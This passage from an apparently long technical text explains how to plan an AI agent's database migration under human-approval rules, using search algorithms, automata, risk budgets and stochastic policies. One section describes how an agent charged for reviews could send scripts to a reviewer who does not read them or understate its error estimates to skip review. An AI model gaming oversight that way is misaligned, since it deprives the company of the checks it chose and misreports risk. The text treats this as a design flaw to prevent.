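It also omits deterrence and accountability. People probably write scripts more carefully when they know that someone will read them, so a company that measured its 2% error rate while reviews were in place may see a higher rate after it stops them. A customer or a court may also want to know who agreed to a change, even if the expected loss was low.

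Correlated errors can reverse the answer. Suppose half of the serious errors are typing mistakes that cost 20 minutes, and reviewers catch all of them. The other half are design mistakes that cost 1,180 minutes, and reviewers catch only 40%, because they share the author's assumptions. The average loss is still 600 and the average catch rate is still 0.7, so the formula still gives 8.4. The true saving is

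0.01 × 1 × 20 + 0.01 × 0.4 × 1,180 = 4.9 minutes,

which is less than the cost of the review. A company should therefore estimate the catch rate separately for the errors that would cost it most.

### Charging the agent for reviews

If an agent's objective includes the cost of reviews, every review it avoids improves its score. That is the intended effect when reviews are optional, but it is a problem when they are mandatory, even if a hard constraint stops the agent from skipping them. Suppose two administrators may approve the migration, and one reads the script for five minutes while the other clicks "approve" within one. The lowest-cost compliant plan always sends the script to the administrator who doesn't read it. An agent that supplies its own error estimates can also avoid reviews by setting those estimates too low. In the example above, with a catch rate of 0.7, asking for a review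 is no longer worthwhile once e falls below 1.2%, so training that rewards the agent for keeping costs low also rewards it for being overconfident.

The alternative is to leave mandatory reviews out of the objective. The company records the five minutes at H1 for its schedule, but the planner counts them as zero. The approved migration then scores 9, and if the company still uses penalties, the thresholds become p > 3 and q > 6 however busy the reviewer is. The argument for this is that the company has already decided to spend the reviewer's time, so the agent has nothing to weigh. The objection is that reviewers' attention is scarce, and an agent has no reason to limit its requests if they don't affect its score. But the company can account for this when it chooses where to put the mandatory checkpoints, and include review time in the objective only for the optional ones.

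Penalties can work well under favourable conditions. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), Overman and Bayati trained one copy of a language model to choose between acting and asking, and another copy to play the human, who chose between trusting and overseeing. Both received the same reward, which fell sharply after an unsafe action and slightly after each request or act of oversight. The 144 scenarios involved software tools, such as one for giving guests access to a smart lock. After training, the agent asked in 99.4% of the risky states and 3.9% of the safe ones.

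That separation is impressive, but the scenarios included the probability and severity of harm for each risky state, which a company would have to estimate. No real person took part. The researchers also deliberately gave the human no power to intervene when the agent chose to act, so nothing else would have stopped the agent if its incentives had been wrong. This is good evidence for using costs to govern optional reviews, but rather weak evidence for using them to govern mandatory ones. Overman and Bayati's theory also includes a version with safety as a hard constraint, in which the agent and the human minimise the cost of oversight only among safe policies.

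### Estimating the costs

A company that has run many migrations can take the durations of backups and conversions from its logs, but a penalty based on average durations can be too low. If nine reviews take 5 minutes and the tenth takes 50, the average is 9.5 minutes. The threshold at that average is 12.5, so a penalty of p = 20 looks safe. But in one case out of ten the threshold is 53, and the agent skips the approval.

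When failures are rare, logs are as weak a guide to costs as they are to an action's effects. If the true failure rate were 2%, 150 migrations in a row would still succeed about 5% of the time, so even a record that long can't comfortably rule out a 2% rate.

For rare events and losses that nobody has suffered yet, the company has to rely on expert judgement. Asking experts for a low, a likely and a high figure is better than asking for a single number, because the range can be used directly in the tests below. Experts can also find it easier to compare options than to put a price on a loss. An administrator may not know what an hour of lost orders is worth, but may know at once whether they would delay the migration by a day to avoid a 1% chance of it.

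A program can also infer costs from what people do, as with the robot that learned when to cross a lawn. Koh and colleagues, who trained it, call reliably converting constraints into costs an open challenge. A company could apply the method to its past migrations, but the costs would reflect its staff's habits as well as their judgement. If administrators usually skipped approval when they were busy, the program would learn to assign a low cost to skipping it.

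### Testing whether the plan changes

Since many of these numbers are guesses, the useful question is how wrong they can be before the planner chooses something else. For the optional review with a catch rate of 0.7, the break-even values are:

| Quantity | Estimate | The review stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 2% | below 1.2% |
| Catch rate | 0.7 | below 0.42 |
| Loss | 600 minutes | below 357 minutes |
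| Cost of the review | 5 minutes | above 8.4 minutes |

Varying the estimates one at a time makes the plan look more robust than it is. If only the error rate is a quarter lower than estimated, the review saves 6.3 minutes and is still worthwhile. If the catch rate is also a quarter lower, the review saves 4.7 minutes and is no longer worthwhile. The company should therefore also run the planner on combinations of low and high values, and give most attention to the estimates that change the answer.

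Scerri and colleagues ran tests like this on Electric Elves. They varied one weight at a time, computed a new policy for each value and counted the states, out of 2,800, in which the assistant would ask its user, delay the meeting or announce whether the user was coming. Small changes around the values they used made little difference to the policy, but small changes elsewhere in the range altered it dramatically.

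In the tests, as the penalty for keeping colleagues waiting rose, the assistant at first asked its user more often, and then less. When the penalty was low, the assistant's mistakes mattered little too, so it decided alone. When the penalty was very high, the risk that the user would be slow to answer was too great, so it again decided alone, even though its decisions were poor. Raising a penalty can therefore make an agent ask less. This effect is hard to predict from the weights, so a company that assigns costs to its reviews should test the high end of the range as well as the likely values.

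Hard constraints make much of this testing unnecessary for the migration. If the agent may never enter X and must get approval before migrating, no error in the costs can make the planner choose S–M–G or S–X–G. The costs then affect only the choice between permitted plans, such as whether to spend another four minutes on the inspection at H2.

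## Finding the cheapest permitted plan

Once the rules are hard constraints and every action has a cost, the planner has to find the cheapest plan that obeys them. So far we have done this by eye, but a program uses a search algorithm. Standard search algorithms have no way to represent a rule such as "get approval before migrating", so much of the work goes into rewriting the rules so that an ordinary search can't break them.

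### Dijkstra's algorithm

The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra devised the standard shortest-path algorithm in 1956 and published it in 1959. For each state, the algorithm stores the cost of the cheapest route to it found so far.

1. Give the starting state the number 0 and every other state the number infinity.
2. Pick the unfinished state with the lowest number and mark it as finished.
3. For each action available there, add the action's cost to the state's number. If the total is lower than the number of the state the action leads to, replace that number and record where the route came from.
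4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the goal is finished, then follow the records back to the start to read off the plan.

Forbidden states are easy to handle. The planner deletes them before it starts, along with any other unsafe states that the backward marking has found. If the graph is too large to write out, the planner generates states as it goes and discards each forbidden one as soon as it appears. With X deleted and no other rule, the search of the migration graph goes like this:

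| State finished | Minutes | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| S | 0 | B gets 3, M gets 4 |
| B | 3 | H1 gets 8 (M keeps 4, because the route through B takes 7) |
| M | 4 | G gets 6, H2 gets 9 |
| G | 6 | The search stops |

The answer is S–M–G, as before. The planner never finishes H1 or H2, because it reaches the goal first.

The search can't later find a cheaper route to a finished state. Such a route would have to pass through an unfinished state, whose number is at least as high as the finished state's, and the rest of the route can't lower the total because no action has a negative cost.

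This argument fails if costs can be negative. Suppose a company tries to encourage its agent to ask for approval by giving each request a cost of −10 minutes. Dijkstra's algorithm may then return the wrong plan. The slower Bellman–Ford algorithm accepts negative costs, but if the agent can ask repeatedly, there is no cheapest plan, because each extra request lowers the total by another 10 minutes.

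### Approvals need memory

Now a person must approve the migration before it happens. Dijkstra's algorithm keeps only one time for M, the 4 minutes of the direct route, so step 3 discards the approved route, which takes 12 minutes to reach M. A planner that checks the approval rule only at the end finds that S–M–G breaks the rule, but it has already discarded the route that obeys it.

The solution is to search the product graph, which adds a record of the relevant history to each state. Here the record is a flag, "approved", which is either "no" or "yes". Every state now has two copies. The action that leads to H1 changes the flag from "no" to "yes", and other actions before the migration leave it alone. The approval rule then becomes an ordinary ban on a state, namely M with the flag at "no". The planner deletes that copy of M together with X and runs the same algorithm as before:

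| State finished | Approved | Minutes | Reached from |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | no | 0 | – |
| B | no | 3 | S |
| H1 | yes | 8 | B |
| M | yes | 12 | H1 |
| G | yes | 14 | M |

The looser rule, that a person must approve something at some point, uses almost the same product graph. Both copies of M are permitted, the step to H2 also sets the flag, and only the copy of G with the flag at "yes" is the goal. The planner reaches M without approval after 4 minutes and G without approval after 6. Since that copy of G isn't the goal, the planner continues, reaching H2 after 9 minutes and finishing the approved copy of G after 10.

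The record can hold more than a yes or no. An approval that expires after 30 minutes needs 31 values, one for "no valid approval" and one for each number of whole minutes left. Each value adds another copy of the graph, so it is best to record only what a rule depends on.

### Using estimates to search less

Dijkstra's algorithm spreads out from the start in every direction, including directions that lead away from the goal. The A* algorithm (pronounced "A-star") uses an estimate of the remaining cost to avoid some of this. For each state n, let g(n) be the cost of the cheapest route found so far and h(n) the estimated cost from n to the goal. In step 2, A* picks the state with the lowest

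f(n) = g(n) + h(n).

If every estimate is zero, A* is the same as Dijkstra's algorithm.

A* finds the cheapest plan if h never overestimates the remaining cost. Suppose the cheapest plan costs 10 and A* is about to accept one that costs 12. Some state on the cheapest plan is still in the queue, and A* has already found the cheapest route to it. Since h doesn't overestimate, f for that state is at most 10, so A* would pick it before accepting the plan that costs 12.

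A* never has to reopen a finished state if h(n) meets a stronger condition. For every action from n, h(n) must be no more than the action's cost plus the estimate for the state it leads to.

The planner can ignore the rules when computing estimates for the constrained problem. Rules only remove plans, so the cheapest permitted route from n costs at least as much as the cheapest unrestricted one. An estimate that never exceeds the unrestricted cost therefore never exceeds the constrained cost either. The stronger condition also carries over, because each action in the product graph has the same cost as the original action it comes from.

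For the migration, the exact costs to the goal without rules are:

| State | S | B | H1 | M | H2 | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes to G | 3 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The 3 at S comes from the plan that deletes the customers' records. The planner will never carry out that plan, but its cost is still a valid lower limit.

Under the looser approval rule, A* starts at S and compares B, with f = 3 + 6 = 9, to the unapproved M, with f = 4 + 2 = 6. It finishes M, then the unapproved G at 6, then B at 9. H1 now has f = 8 + 6 = 14 and H2 has f = 9 + 1 = 10, so A* finishes H2 next and reaches the approved G at 10. Unlike Dijkstra's algorithm, it never finishes H1. Under the stricter rule, both algorithms finish the same five states.

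Barrett, Bisset and colleagues (2008) tested this kind of goal-directed search on larger networks with rules on the route. Goal direction made the search considerably faster on some types of network. Searching from both ends at once also helped, but combining the two methods didn't.

Estimates that ignore the rules become less informative as the rules get stricter. At S the estimate is 3 minutes, while the fastest approved plan takes 14. The planner can improve the estimate by keeping the rules that are easy to enforce. For example, banning X raises the estimate at S from 3 to 6 minutes.

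The reverse is unsafe. An estimate computed with the approval rule in force may be too high once the company drops that rule, and A* could then return a plan that isn't the cheapest. (Estimates from a language model have a similar problem, because nothing guarantees that they stay below the true cost.)

### Rules as automata

A yes/no flag is the simplest case of a more general method. In *Formal-language-constrained path problems*, Barrett, Jacob and Marathe (2000) studied graphs in which each edge has a label and a cost. A rule specifies which sequences of labels are allowed, and the task is to find the cheapest path whose labels form an allowed sequence. This suits travel planning, where a rule might forbid a traveller who has left the car at home from driving later in the trip. Barrett, Bisset and colleagues wrote the first implementation for a traffic project at Los Alamos National Laboratory.

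The method works for any rule that a finite automaton can check. A finite automaton is a very small program that reads a sequence one item at a time and remembers only which of a fixed number of conditions it is in. For "approval before migration", three conditions are enough:

| Condition | If the next state has the new data live | If a person has approved | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Broken | Approved | Waiting |
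| Approved | Approved | Approved | Approved |
| Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken |

If both columns apply while the automaton is in "waiting", it moves to "broken", because the approval has to come first. A plan obeys the rule if the automaton ends in "waiting" or "approved".

To combine the automaton with the task graph, the planner pairs each state s with a condition q. Let δ(q, s′) be the automaton's condition after it reads s′. An action from s to s′ then becomes an action

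from (s, q) to (s′, δ(q, s′)),

with the same cost. The planner searches for the cheapest path from the start to any pair in which the task is done and the automaton accepts. A graph with 7 states and an automaton with 3 conditions give at most 21 pairs. "Broken" is permanent, so the planner can delete every pair that contains it, which leaves the flag from before.

*Relations between automata and the simple k-path problem* (2014) proves that this method finds the cheapest accepted path in time close to the size of the automaton that expresses the rule. Database researchers use the same construction to search for labelled paths, and *Output-Sensitive Evaluation of Regular Path Queries* (2024) describes it as standard there.

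A finite automaton cannot express some rules, such as "restore exactly as many backups as you make" when the number of backups is unlimited, because it would have to count indefinitely.

### Writing rules in temporal logic

People rarely want to draw automata by hand. They can write the rule as a formula and let a program translate it. Zaman and Neary (2026), in *When Automata Meet Streams*, do this for robots, using linear temporal logic over finite traces, or LTLf. A trace is the sequence of states that a plan passes through. The logic adds a few operators to "and", "or" and "not", including "always", "eventually", "next" and "until". The approval rule might become

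(not migrated) until approved.

This formula is slightly stricter than it looks, because "until" requires the approval to happen eventually, even in a plan that never migrates anything. With X allowed, the three-minute plan S–X–G violates the formula but satisfies the SometimeBefore rule, which requires approval only if the data is migrated. Anyone writing rules in this logic should test them on a few plans that clearly comply or clearly don't.

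In the worst case, translating a formula into an automaton produces one whose size is doubly exponential in the formula's length n, growing like 2 to the power 2ⁿ. For n = 5, that is about 4.3 billion. Approval rules produce far smaller automata, but their sizes multiply when several are combined. Ten rules with three conditions each allow 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, though a plan may never reach most of them.

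PDDL3 avoids the general translation by offering a short list of rule types, each of which needs little memory. Mantenoglou and colleagues work with five of them:

| Rule | Meaning | Migration example | What the planner has to remember |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always(φ) | φ is true in every state | The records exist somewhere | Nothing |
| Sometime(φ) | φ is true in at least one state | A test restore has succeeded | Whether φ has been true |
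| AtMostOnce(φ) | φ is true during at most one unbroken period | The tables are locked only once | Whether φ has been true, and whether it still is |
| SometimeBefore(φ, ψ) | ψ was true before φ is | Approval before migration | Whether ψ has been true |
| SometimeAfter(φ, ψ) | Whenever φ is true, ψ is true then or later | Inspection after migration | Whether φ is still waiting for ψ |

### Compiling the rules away

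A compiler can rewrite the action model to express the rules as ordinary facts, preconditions and effects, so that an unmodified planner can solve the resulting problem. For SometimeBefore, the compiler adds a fact that means "ψ has been true" and makes it a precondition of any action that would make φ true.

The compiler uses regression to work out which actions need a new precondition. Regression turns a condition on the state after an action into a condition on the state before it. A fact p is true after an action if the action makes p true, or if p was already true and the action doesn't make it false.

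Take the rule that the records must always exist somewhere: old-data-live or new-data-live or backup-exists. After drop-live-data, old-data-live is false and the other two facts are unchanged, so the condition beforehand is

new-data-live or backup-exists.

The compiler adds this as a precondition of drop-live-data, and no other action needs a new one. Weld and Etzioni's test on each action has the same effect, but their planner applies it during the search, while the compiler does the work once before the search begins.

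Mantenoglou and colleagues built a compiler of this kind, LiftedTCORE, and a simpler one called LCC. LCC lets an action that breaks a rule happen in the model and then blocks every later action, so the plan can't be completed. Because it detects violations afterward instead of predicting them, the planner examines some states it could have skipped. LCC also adds a final action that checks the last state, since no later action would reveal a violation there.

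Zaman and Neary's compiler, SAM-TD, uses a single fact called Valid, which is true at the start and required by the goal. Any violation makes it false, and no action can make it true again. A violation therefore makes the planner's estimate of the remaining cost infinite, so the planner abandons that branch at once.

They chose this over extra preconditions because preconditions with many alternatives can greatly increase the number of actions in the planning problem. If m rules each leave d ways for an action to be acceptable, the common planner Fast Downward may create up to dᵐ copies of the action. In their robot tests, the version with preconditions ran out of planning time with only a few rules in two of the three environments. In the third, it ran out of memory at 15 rules, before the planner had started.

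In models compiled by LCC or SAM-TD, an action that breaks a rule is still available, and taking it only makes the goal unreachable. This is harmless while the planner returns complete plans, but an agent shouldn't treat the list of available actions in such a model as a list of permitted ones.

### Several checkpoints

Larger tasks may need several approvals, for example from the database team, the security team and the legal department. If the order is fixed, the planner only has to track how many approvals the agent has. With k checkpoints, this count runs from 0 to k, so the product graph has at most k + 1 copies of each state. The migration's two checkpoints need three copies.

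If the agent may collect the approvals in any order, a count isn't enough. An agent with the security team's approval is in a different position from one with the legal department's, even though each has one. The planner has to remember the exact set, and k checkpoints have 2ᵏ possible sets:

| Checkpoints | Copies, fixed order | Copies, any order |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 |
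| 20 | 21 | 1,048,576 |

A fixed order can save a lot of computation, but it may also rule out the fastest plan. If the legal department always comes first and takes a day to answer, everyone else has to wait that day.

In *The Routing Problem with “K” Specified Nodes*, Saksena and Kumar (1966) proposed an early shortcut for computing the shortest route through a set of required nodes. Their method combined the shortest path to one required node with the shortest continuation that visited enough of the others. It discarded the combination if both pieces visited the same required node.

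Dreyfus (1969) pointed out this error, among others in published methods, in a review of the field, *An Appraisal of Some Shortest-Path Algorithms*. The best route may join the first piece to a slightly longer continuation that avoids the repeat, but the method never checks that continuation. In Dreyfus's five-node example, the method gives a route of length 7 although there is one of length 4.

Dreyfus's own method allows the route to pass through a node more than once. The planner first finds the shortest distance between every pair of nodes, then solves a travelling-salesman problem, which means finding the shortest route through a list of cities. If every node is required, the original problem is a travelling-salesman problem, so any method that is always fast for one would be fast for the other.

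The best-known exact method for the traveling salesman problem also works with sets and takes roughly k² · 2ᵏ steps, or about 100,000 for ten cities and 420 million for twenty. Trying every order of twenty cities would mean checking about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ of them. But the method works only if the distances between the required nodes are fixed. If an approval changes those distances by opening actions that were closed before, the planner has to search the product graph.

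Many tasks with twenty approvals are easier to plan than the table suggests. If twenty databases each need one approval and don't affect each other, the company can plan twenty small migrations separately.

### Why states should be allowed to repeat

Forbidding an agent from visiting the same state twice can make planning very hard, though it would stop the agent from going round in circles.

Suppose the agent opens a migration tool (C), must visit an approval page (H), and finishes the task (G) from the tool. It can also reach the approval page by a slow route through a ticket system (D).

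| Action | Minutes |
|---|---|
| S–C | 1 |
| C–H | 1 |
| H–C | 1 |
| C–G | 1 |
| S–D | 5 |
| D–H | 5 |

The obvious plan is S–C–H–C–G, which takes 4 minutes and visits C twice. If the agent may not repeat a state, it has to take S–D–H–C–G, which goes through the ticket system and takes 12 minutes.

If a plan can repeat states, the planner can find the cheapest route to H and the cheapest route from H to the goal separately, then join them. With repeats banned, the route from H can't use any state already visited, so the planner may have to try many different routes to H.

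In *The Directed Homeomorphism Problem*, Fortune, Hopcroft and Wyllie worked out which patterns of required connections cause this trouble in directed graphs, where each edge can be used in only one direction. The problem is NP-complete even with a single required node, H, between the start and the goal, so a fast method for every case would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems, including map colouring, for which nobody has found one. Planning a route through H is the same as finding a path from the start to H and another from H to the goal that share no node except H. *Shortest k-Disjoint Paths via Determinants* (2018) reviews later results on such paths.

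La Paugh and Rivest, in *The subgraph homeomorphism problem*, found a fast test for a loop through three given nodes when edges work both ways, but in directed graphs the problem is NP-complete even for two given nodes.

Fortune and colleagues showed that the problem is also easy on directed graphs without cycles. The migration graph has no cycles, so the agent can never return to a state it has left, and banning repeated states rules out no plans.

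For graphs with cycles, the company should drop the ban and use the product graph, where C before approval and C after approval are different states. The 4-minute plan then doesn't repeat any state. A fastest plan never needs to visit the same product state twice, because removing the loop between the two visits can't make the plan slower. The search therefore avoids pointless loops without a rule against them.

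### Plans under a budget

A budget limits the total of a second quantity, such as risk, money or downtime. The previous section compared three ways to migrate under a 4% limit on the risk of a long outage. To search for the best one, the planner can assign the risk to the step that changes the data: 5 percentage points without a backup, 4 with a backup, and 1 if a person has also approved the script. The example here again leaves out the approval rule, and it adds a second backup service that takes 5 minutes instead of 3.

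Dijkstra's algorithm keeps only the cheapest route to each state. With a budget, the cheapest route may use up too much of it, so the planner keeps several labels for each state, each with a cost and a risk. It discards a label if the risk is over budget, or if another label for the same state is at least as good on both measures and better on one. The second kind of label is called dominated. The possible labels for M are:

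| Route to M | Minutes | Risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| S–M | 4 | 5% | Over budget |
| S–B–M | 7 | 4% | Kept |
| S–B–M with the slower backup | 9 | 4% | Dominated |
| S–B–H1–M | 12 | 1% | Kept |

The planner discards the slower backup at B, before it considers M. Both remaining routes reach G two minutes later, and the planner chooses the 9-minute plan.

The planner keeps the 12-minute label because a later step could rule out the 7-minute route. If closing the task added another 2 percentage points of risk, the 7-minute route would exceed the risk budget at 6%, while the 12-minute route would stay within it at 3%.

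This method is called label-setting, and it can be slow because a state may collect a huge number of labels. Suppose a migration has n stages, and stage i takes either aᵢ minutes of the agent's time or aᵢ minutes of downtime. To keep both agent time and downtime to at most half of a₁ + … + aₙ, a plan must split the numbers into two groups with equal sums. This is the partition problem, which is NP-hard, so planning under a budget is NP-hard too. If the numbers are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, each double the last, every combination of choices gives a different pair of totals, and no pair dominates another. Twenty stages then produce 1,048,576 labels.

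Ordinary budgets are much easier to handle. If a company limits downtime to 30 minutes and counts in whole minutes, each state has at most 31 undominated labels, because the planner keeps only the cheapest route for each amount of downtime from 0 to 30. The planner can round risks to whole steps in the same way. Rounding up ensures that every plan it accepts is within the budget, but it may exclude a plan that is only just within the budget.

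Carlyle, Royset and Wood (2007), in *Lagrangian Relaxation and Enumeration for Solving Constrained Shortest-Path Problems*, use prices instead of labels. A price λ on risk can miss the best plan, as the previous section showed, but it still narrows the search. Score each plan as

minutes + λ · (risk − budget).

With λ = 2 minutes per percentage point, the three plans score:

- S–M–G: 6 + 2 × (5 − 4) = 8
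- S–B–M–G: 9 + 2 × (4 − 4) = 9
- S–B–H1–M–G: 14 + 2 × (1 − 4) = 8

For any plan within the budget, the added term is zero or negative, so the plan takes at least as many minutes as its score. No permitted plan therefore takes less than 8 minutes. The approved plan is within the budget and takes 14, so the best one takes between 8 and 14. The algorithm then lists the plans that score no more than 14, checks them, and finds S–B–M–G, which takes 9 minutes. On a large graph, a well-chosen weight in the added term leaves a small gap between the two bounds, so there are few plans to list.

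### Offering a reviewer alternatives

Showing a reviewer a few ranked plans lets them choose among alternatives instead of only accepting or refusing the cheapest one. Jin Yen's 1971 algorithm is the usual way to produce such a ranking.

Yen's algorithm starts with the cheapest plan. For each state along it, the algorithm keeps the plan up to that point, blocks the next action, and finds the cheapest way to the goal that doesn't revisit an earlier state. The cheapest of the resulting plans is the second-cheapest overall, and the algorithm repeats the process to find the third.

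In the migration's product graph, the fastest permitted plan is S–B–H1–M–G, which takes 14 minutes. With the approval rule in force, S, B and H1 have no other permitted action that leads to the goal. At M, blocking the direct step to G leaves the route through H2, which gives the only other plan and takes 18 minutes in total. The reviewer at H1 can see that a final inspection would add four minutes and decide whether it is worth the time.

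For larger tasks, the plans on the list are more alike. If the agent has to back up ten databases, the cheapest ten plans may differ only in the order of the backups. The company should filter the list so that the reviewer sees plans that differ in something important, such as whether they include an inspection.

A reviewer may also reject a plan for a reason that isn't in the model, such as a disk too small to hold both the backup and the new tables. Forbidding only that plan isn't enough, because the planner will probably return another with the same problem. *A Conflict-driven Interface between Symbolic Planning and Nonlinear Constraint Solving* (Ortiz-Haro, Karpas and colleagues, 2022) addresses this for robots. An ordinary planner proposes a sequence of actions, and a second program checks whether the robot's arms can physically carry it out. If they can't, the second program looks for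 a minimal set of conflicting requirements, where removing any one would resolve the conflict. It then rewrites the planning problem to forbid every plan that contains the conflict, and the planner tries again. This method found a solution in a few seconds on three kinds of robot task that needed long sequences of actions.

The same loop can save work when there are many rules. The planner starts with no rules and adds one only when a plan breaks it. For the migration, it would first propose S–X–G at 3 minutes, then S–M–G at 6 minutes once X is forbidden, and then the approved plan at 14 minutes. If the planner finds the cheapest plan each time, the first one that obeys every rule is also the cheapest permitted plan, because adding the remaining rules could only eliminate other plans.

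### How hard the search becomes

| Rule | Method | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden state | Delete it, then use Dijkstra's algorithm or A* | No extra states |
| Approval before an action | Product graph with one flag | Up to 2 times the states |
| Any rule that an automaton with q conditions can check | Product graph | Up to q times the states |
| k checkpoints in a fixed order | Product graph with a counter | Up to k + 1 times the states |
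| k checkpoints in any order | Product graph with a set | Up to 2ᵏ times the states |
| A required state, with no state repeated | Easy without cycles | NP-complete in directed graphs generally |
| A budget | Label-setting, or prices followed by a list of plans | NP-hard, but at most R + 1 labels per state for a whole-number budget R |
| The K cheapest plans | Yen's algorithm | About K searches for each state on a plan |

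Most of these running times are multiples of the number of states, which can double with each added fact. An algorithm can therefore be fast for the size of its graph but too slow to use, even when the facts and actions that generate the graph have a short description. Deciding from that description whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the input, however long it takes, and the PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in the class. Most computer scientists believe that they are harder than NP-complete problems.

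Finding the cheapest plan is hard in the worst case partly because even the shortest plan can be extremely long. Thirty switches can be wired to work like a binary counter, so that turning them all on takes 2³⁰ − 1 steps, or more than a billion. Database migrations don't work this way. Adding PDDL3-style rules doesn't make the worst case much worse, because Mantenoglou and colleagues' compilers run in polynomial time as long as the rules don't nest "for every" and "there exists" too deeply.

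Two recent studies tested what is practical. Mantenoglou and colleagues made 280 tasks from the seven domains of the latest International Planning Competition, added rules that interfered with a good plan, and allowed 30 minutes for each. Zaman and Neary used 30 older tasks with up to 128 rules and allowed three minutes. Both tested TCORE, an older compiler that first writes out each action for every combination of objects.

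| Compiler | Tasks with many objects | Tasks with up to 128 rules |
|---|---|---|
| LCC | 246 of 280 | 22 of 30 |
| TCORE | 245 of 280 | 30 of 30 |
| LiftedTCORE | 238 of 280 | 22 of 30 |
| SAM-TD | – | 30 of 30 |

The best compiler depends on whether a task has many objects or many rules. On the 280 tasks, TCORE took around five seconds and produced about 21,000 actions on average, while LCC took a few thousandths of a second and produced 8. But LCC adds every rule to every action. On the storage tasks, it handled only one rule within the time limit, while TCORE and SAM-TD handled all 128. A compiler that used general automata solved 158 of the 200 tasks whose features it supported, and LCC solved 173 of them, so the short list of PDDL3 rules seems to have some advantage over full temporal logic.

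None of these scores measures how often the planner found the cheapest plan. Both comparisons used LAMA, a planner that looks for a good plan quickly, and stopped it at the first plan it found. These plans obey the rules, but a cheaper permitted plan may exist. A company that needs proof that its plan is the cheapest has to use something like A* with cost estimates that are never too high, and can expect to solve smaller tasks. For a migration, it would be reasonable to take the first permitted plan and let the planner keep looking for a faster one until the agent has to start.

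## Planning for uncertain outcomes and unavailable reviewers

The search methods in the previous section return a fixed list of actions. That is enough if every action has one possible result and the reviewer always says yes. In practice, reviewers refuse scripts or don't answer, and conversions sometimes fail.

Suppose the reviewer at H1 approves each request with probability 0.8. After a refusal, the agent spends three minutes revising the script and asks again. No fixed list of actions fits this. The list "back up, ask, migrate, close" fails one time in five, and a list with a revision and a second request is wrong the rest of the time. The agent needs a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state it may reach. If R is the state after a refusal, the policy is:

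| State | Action | Minutes | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | Take a backup | 3 | B |
| B | Ask for approval | 5 | H1 with probability 0.8, R with probability 0.2 |
| R | Revise the script | 3 | B |
| H1 | Migrate the data | 4 | M |
| M | Close the task | 2 | G |

The agent could instead follow a plan that assumes the usual outcome, and make a new plan whenever something else happens. This works for refusals, which leave the database unchanged, but not for outcomes that nobody can undo. *Solving Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Scalarisation* (Schmalz and Trevizan, 2025) uses a test problem in which a driver has a 50% chance of a flat tyre on each road between cities. The car holds one spare, and only some cities stock them. A planner that assumes the tyres will hold may choose a short route with no spares on it, and making a new plan can't help a driver who is already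 stranded.

### The average cost of an approval

Let A be the expected cost of getting approval. The agent always pays 5 minutes for a review. With probability 0.2 it also pays 3 for a revision and is then back where it started, so

A = 5 + 0.2 × (3 + A),

which gives A = 7. The compliant plan S–B–H1–M–G therefore rises from 14 minutes to 16 on average, although no single migration takes 16. In 80% of cases it takes 14 minutes, in 16% it takes 22, and in the remaining 4% it takes at least 30.

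This calculation assumes that requests are independent, so each has a 0.8 chance of approval whatever happened before. If revised scripts have a 0.95 chance, approval takes 6.7 minutes on average. If a refusal means that the reviewer dislikes the whole idea, and the chance falls to 0.5, approval takes 8.2 minutes. To use chances that change after a refusal, the planner needs a state that records whether one has occurred.

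Assuming independence also means that revising the script doesn't affect the reviewer's answer, so the revision wastes three minutes. An agent that could ask again immediately would need only 5/0.8 = 6.25 minutes on average, so the planner would have it keep resubmitting the same script. The policy above avoids this only because the graph has no other action in R.

A task of this kind is a stochastic shortest-path problem. It has states, goals and costs like any planning problem, but action a leads from state s to state s′ only with some probability P(s′ | s, a), and every cost must be positive. The solution is the policy that reaches a goal with probability 1 at the lowest expected cost. If V(s) is the lowest expected cost from s, then V is 0 at a goal, and everywhere else

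V(s) = min over actions a of [cost(a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)],

where the sum runs over the possible next states. A planner can solve these equations by starting with a guess and applying them repeatedly. In the migration, V(H1) is 4 + 2 = 6, so the equation for B becomes V(B) = 10.4 + 0.2 · V(B). Starting from 0, the values are 10.4, 12.48, 12.896 and so on, approaching 13. The backup adds 3, which gives 16 again.

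### Limiting the chance of disaster

The constrained version of the problem adds a risk budget, Δ, which limits the total chance of entering a forbidden state. The planner then looks for the policy with the lowest expected cost among those whose risk stays within Δ.

Schmalz and Trevizan limit averages instead of probabilities. Each action has a main cost and one or more secondary costs, such as fuel or money, and the expected total of each secondary cost must stay within a limit. This method can also limit the probability of entering a forbidden state if the only action in such a state ends the task and has a secondary cost of 1, while all other actions have a secondary cost of 0. The agent can incur the cost of 1 at most once, so the expected total equals that probability.

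The definition also assumes that the agent can always reach the goal, but it can't once the records are gone. In their experiments, Schmalz and Trevizan therefore give every state a "give up" action that ends the task with a large penalty. If the penalty is only 10 minutes, the best policy for the migration is to give up at the start, because finishing takes 16 minutes on average.

Risks per step add up over a long task, just as risk budgets per task add up over many tasks. Suppose 2% of conversions destroy the live data and, independently, 5% of backups are unusable. A migration with a backup then loses the records with probability 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.1%. Over 1,000 such migrations, or 1,000 equally risky steps of one task, the chance of at least one loss is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. To keep the total below 1%, the risk per step would have to be about 0.001%, a hundred times lower.

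The 63% figure assumes that the risks of the steps are independent. If all 1,000 migrations rely on the same backup software, they may succeed or fail together, which would make a loss less likely but much larger. A planner that doesn't know how the risks are related can add them up, because the sum is never less than the chance of at least one loss. The sum is also close to that chance when the risks are small. Ten steps at 0.1% add up to 1%, compared with 0.996% if the steps are independent.

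Setting Δ to zero has the same effect as the backward computation of unsafe states, which ignores how unlikely an outcome is. Every way of converting the data carries some risk here, and testing the backup first lowers that risk but does not remove it, so the only policy left is never to migrate.

Zero is still a reasonable limit for rules about the agent's own actions. The agent can always avoid an unapproved migration by not migrating, but it can't ensure that a disk will work. The company can therefore allow no unapproved migrations and set a small positive limit on lost records.

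### Counting expected visits

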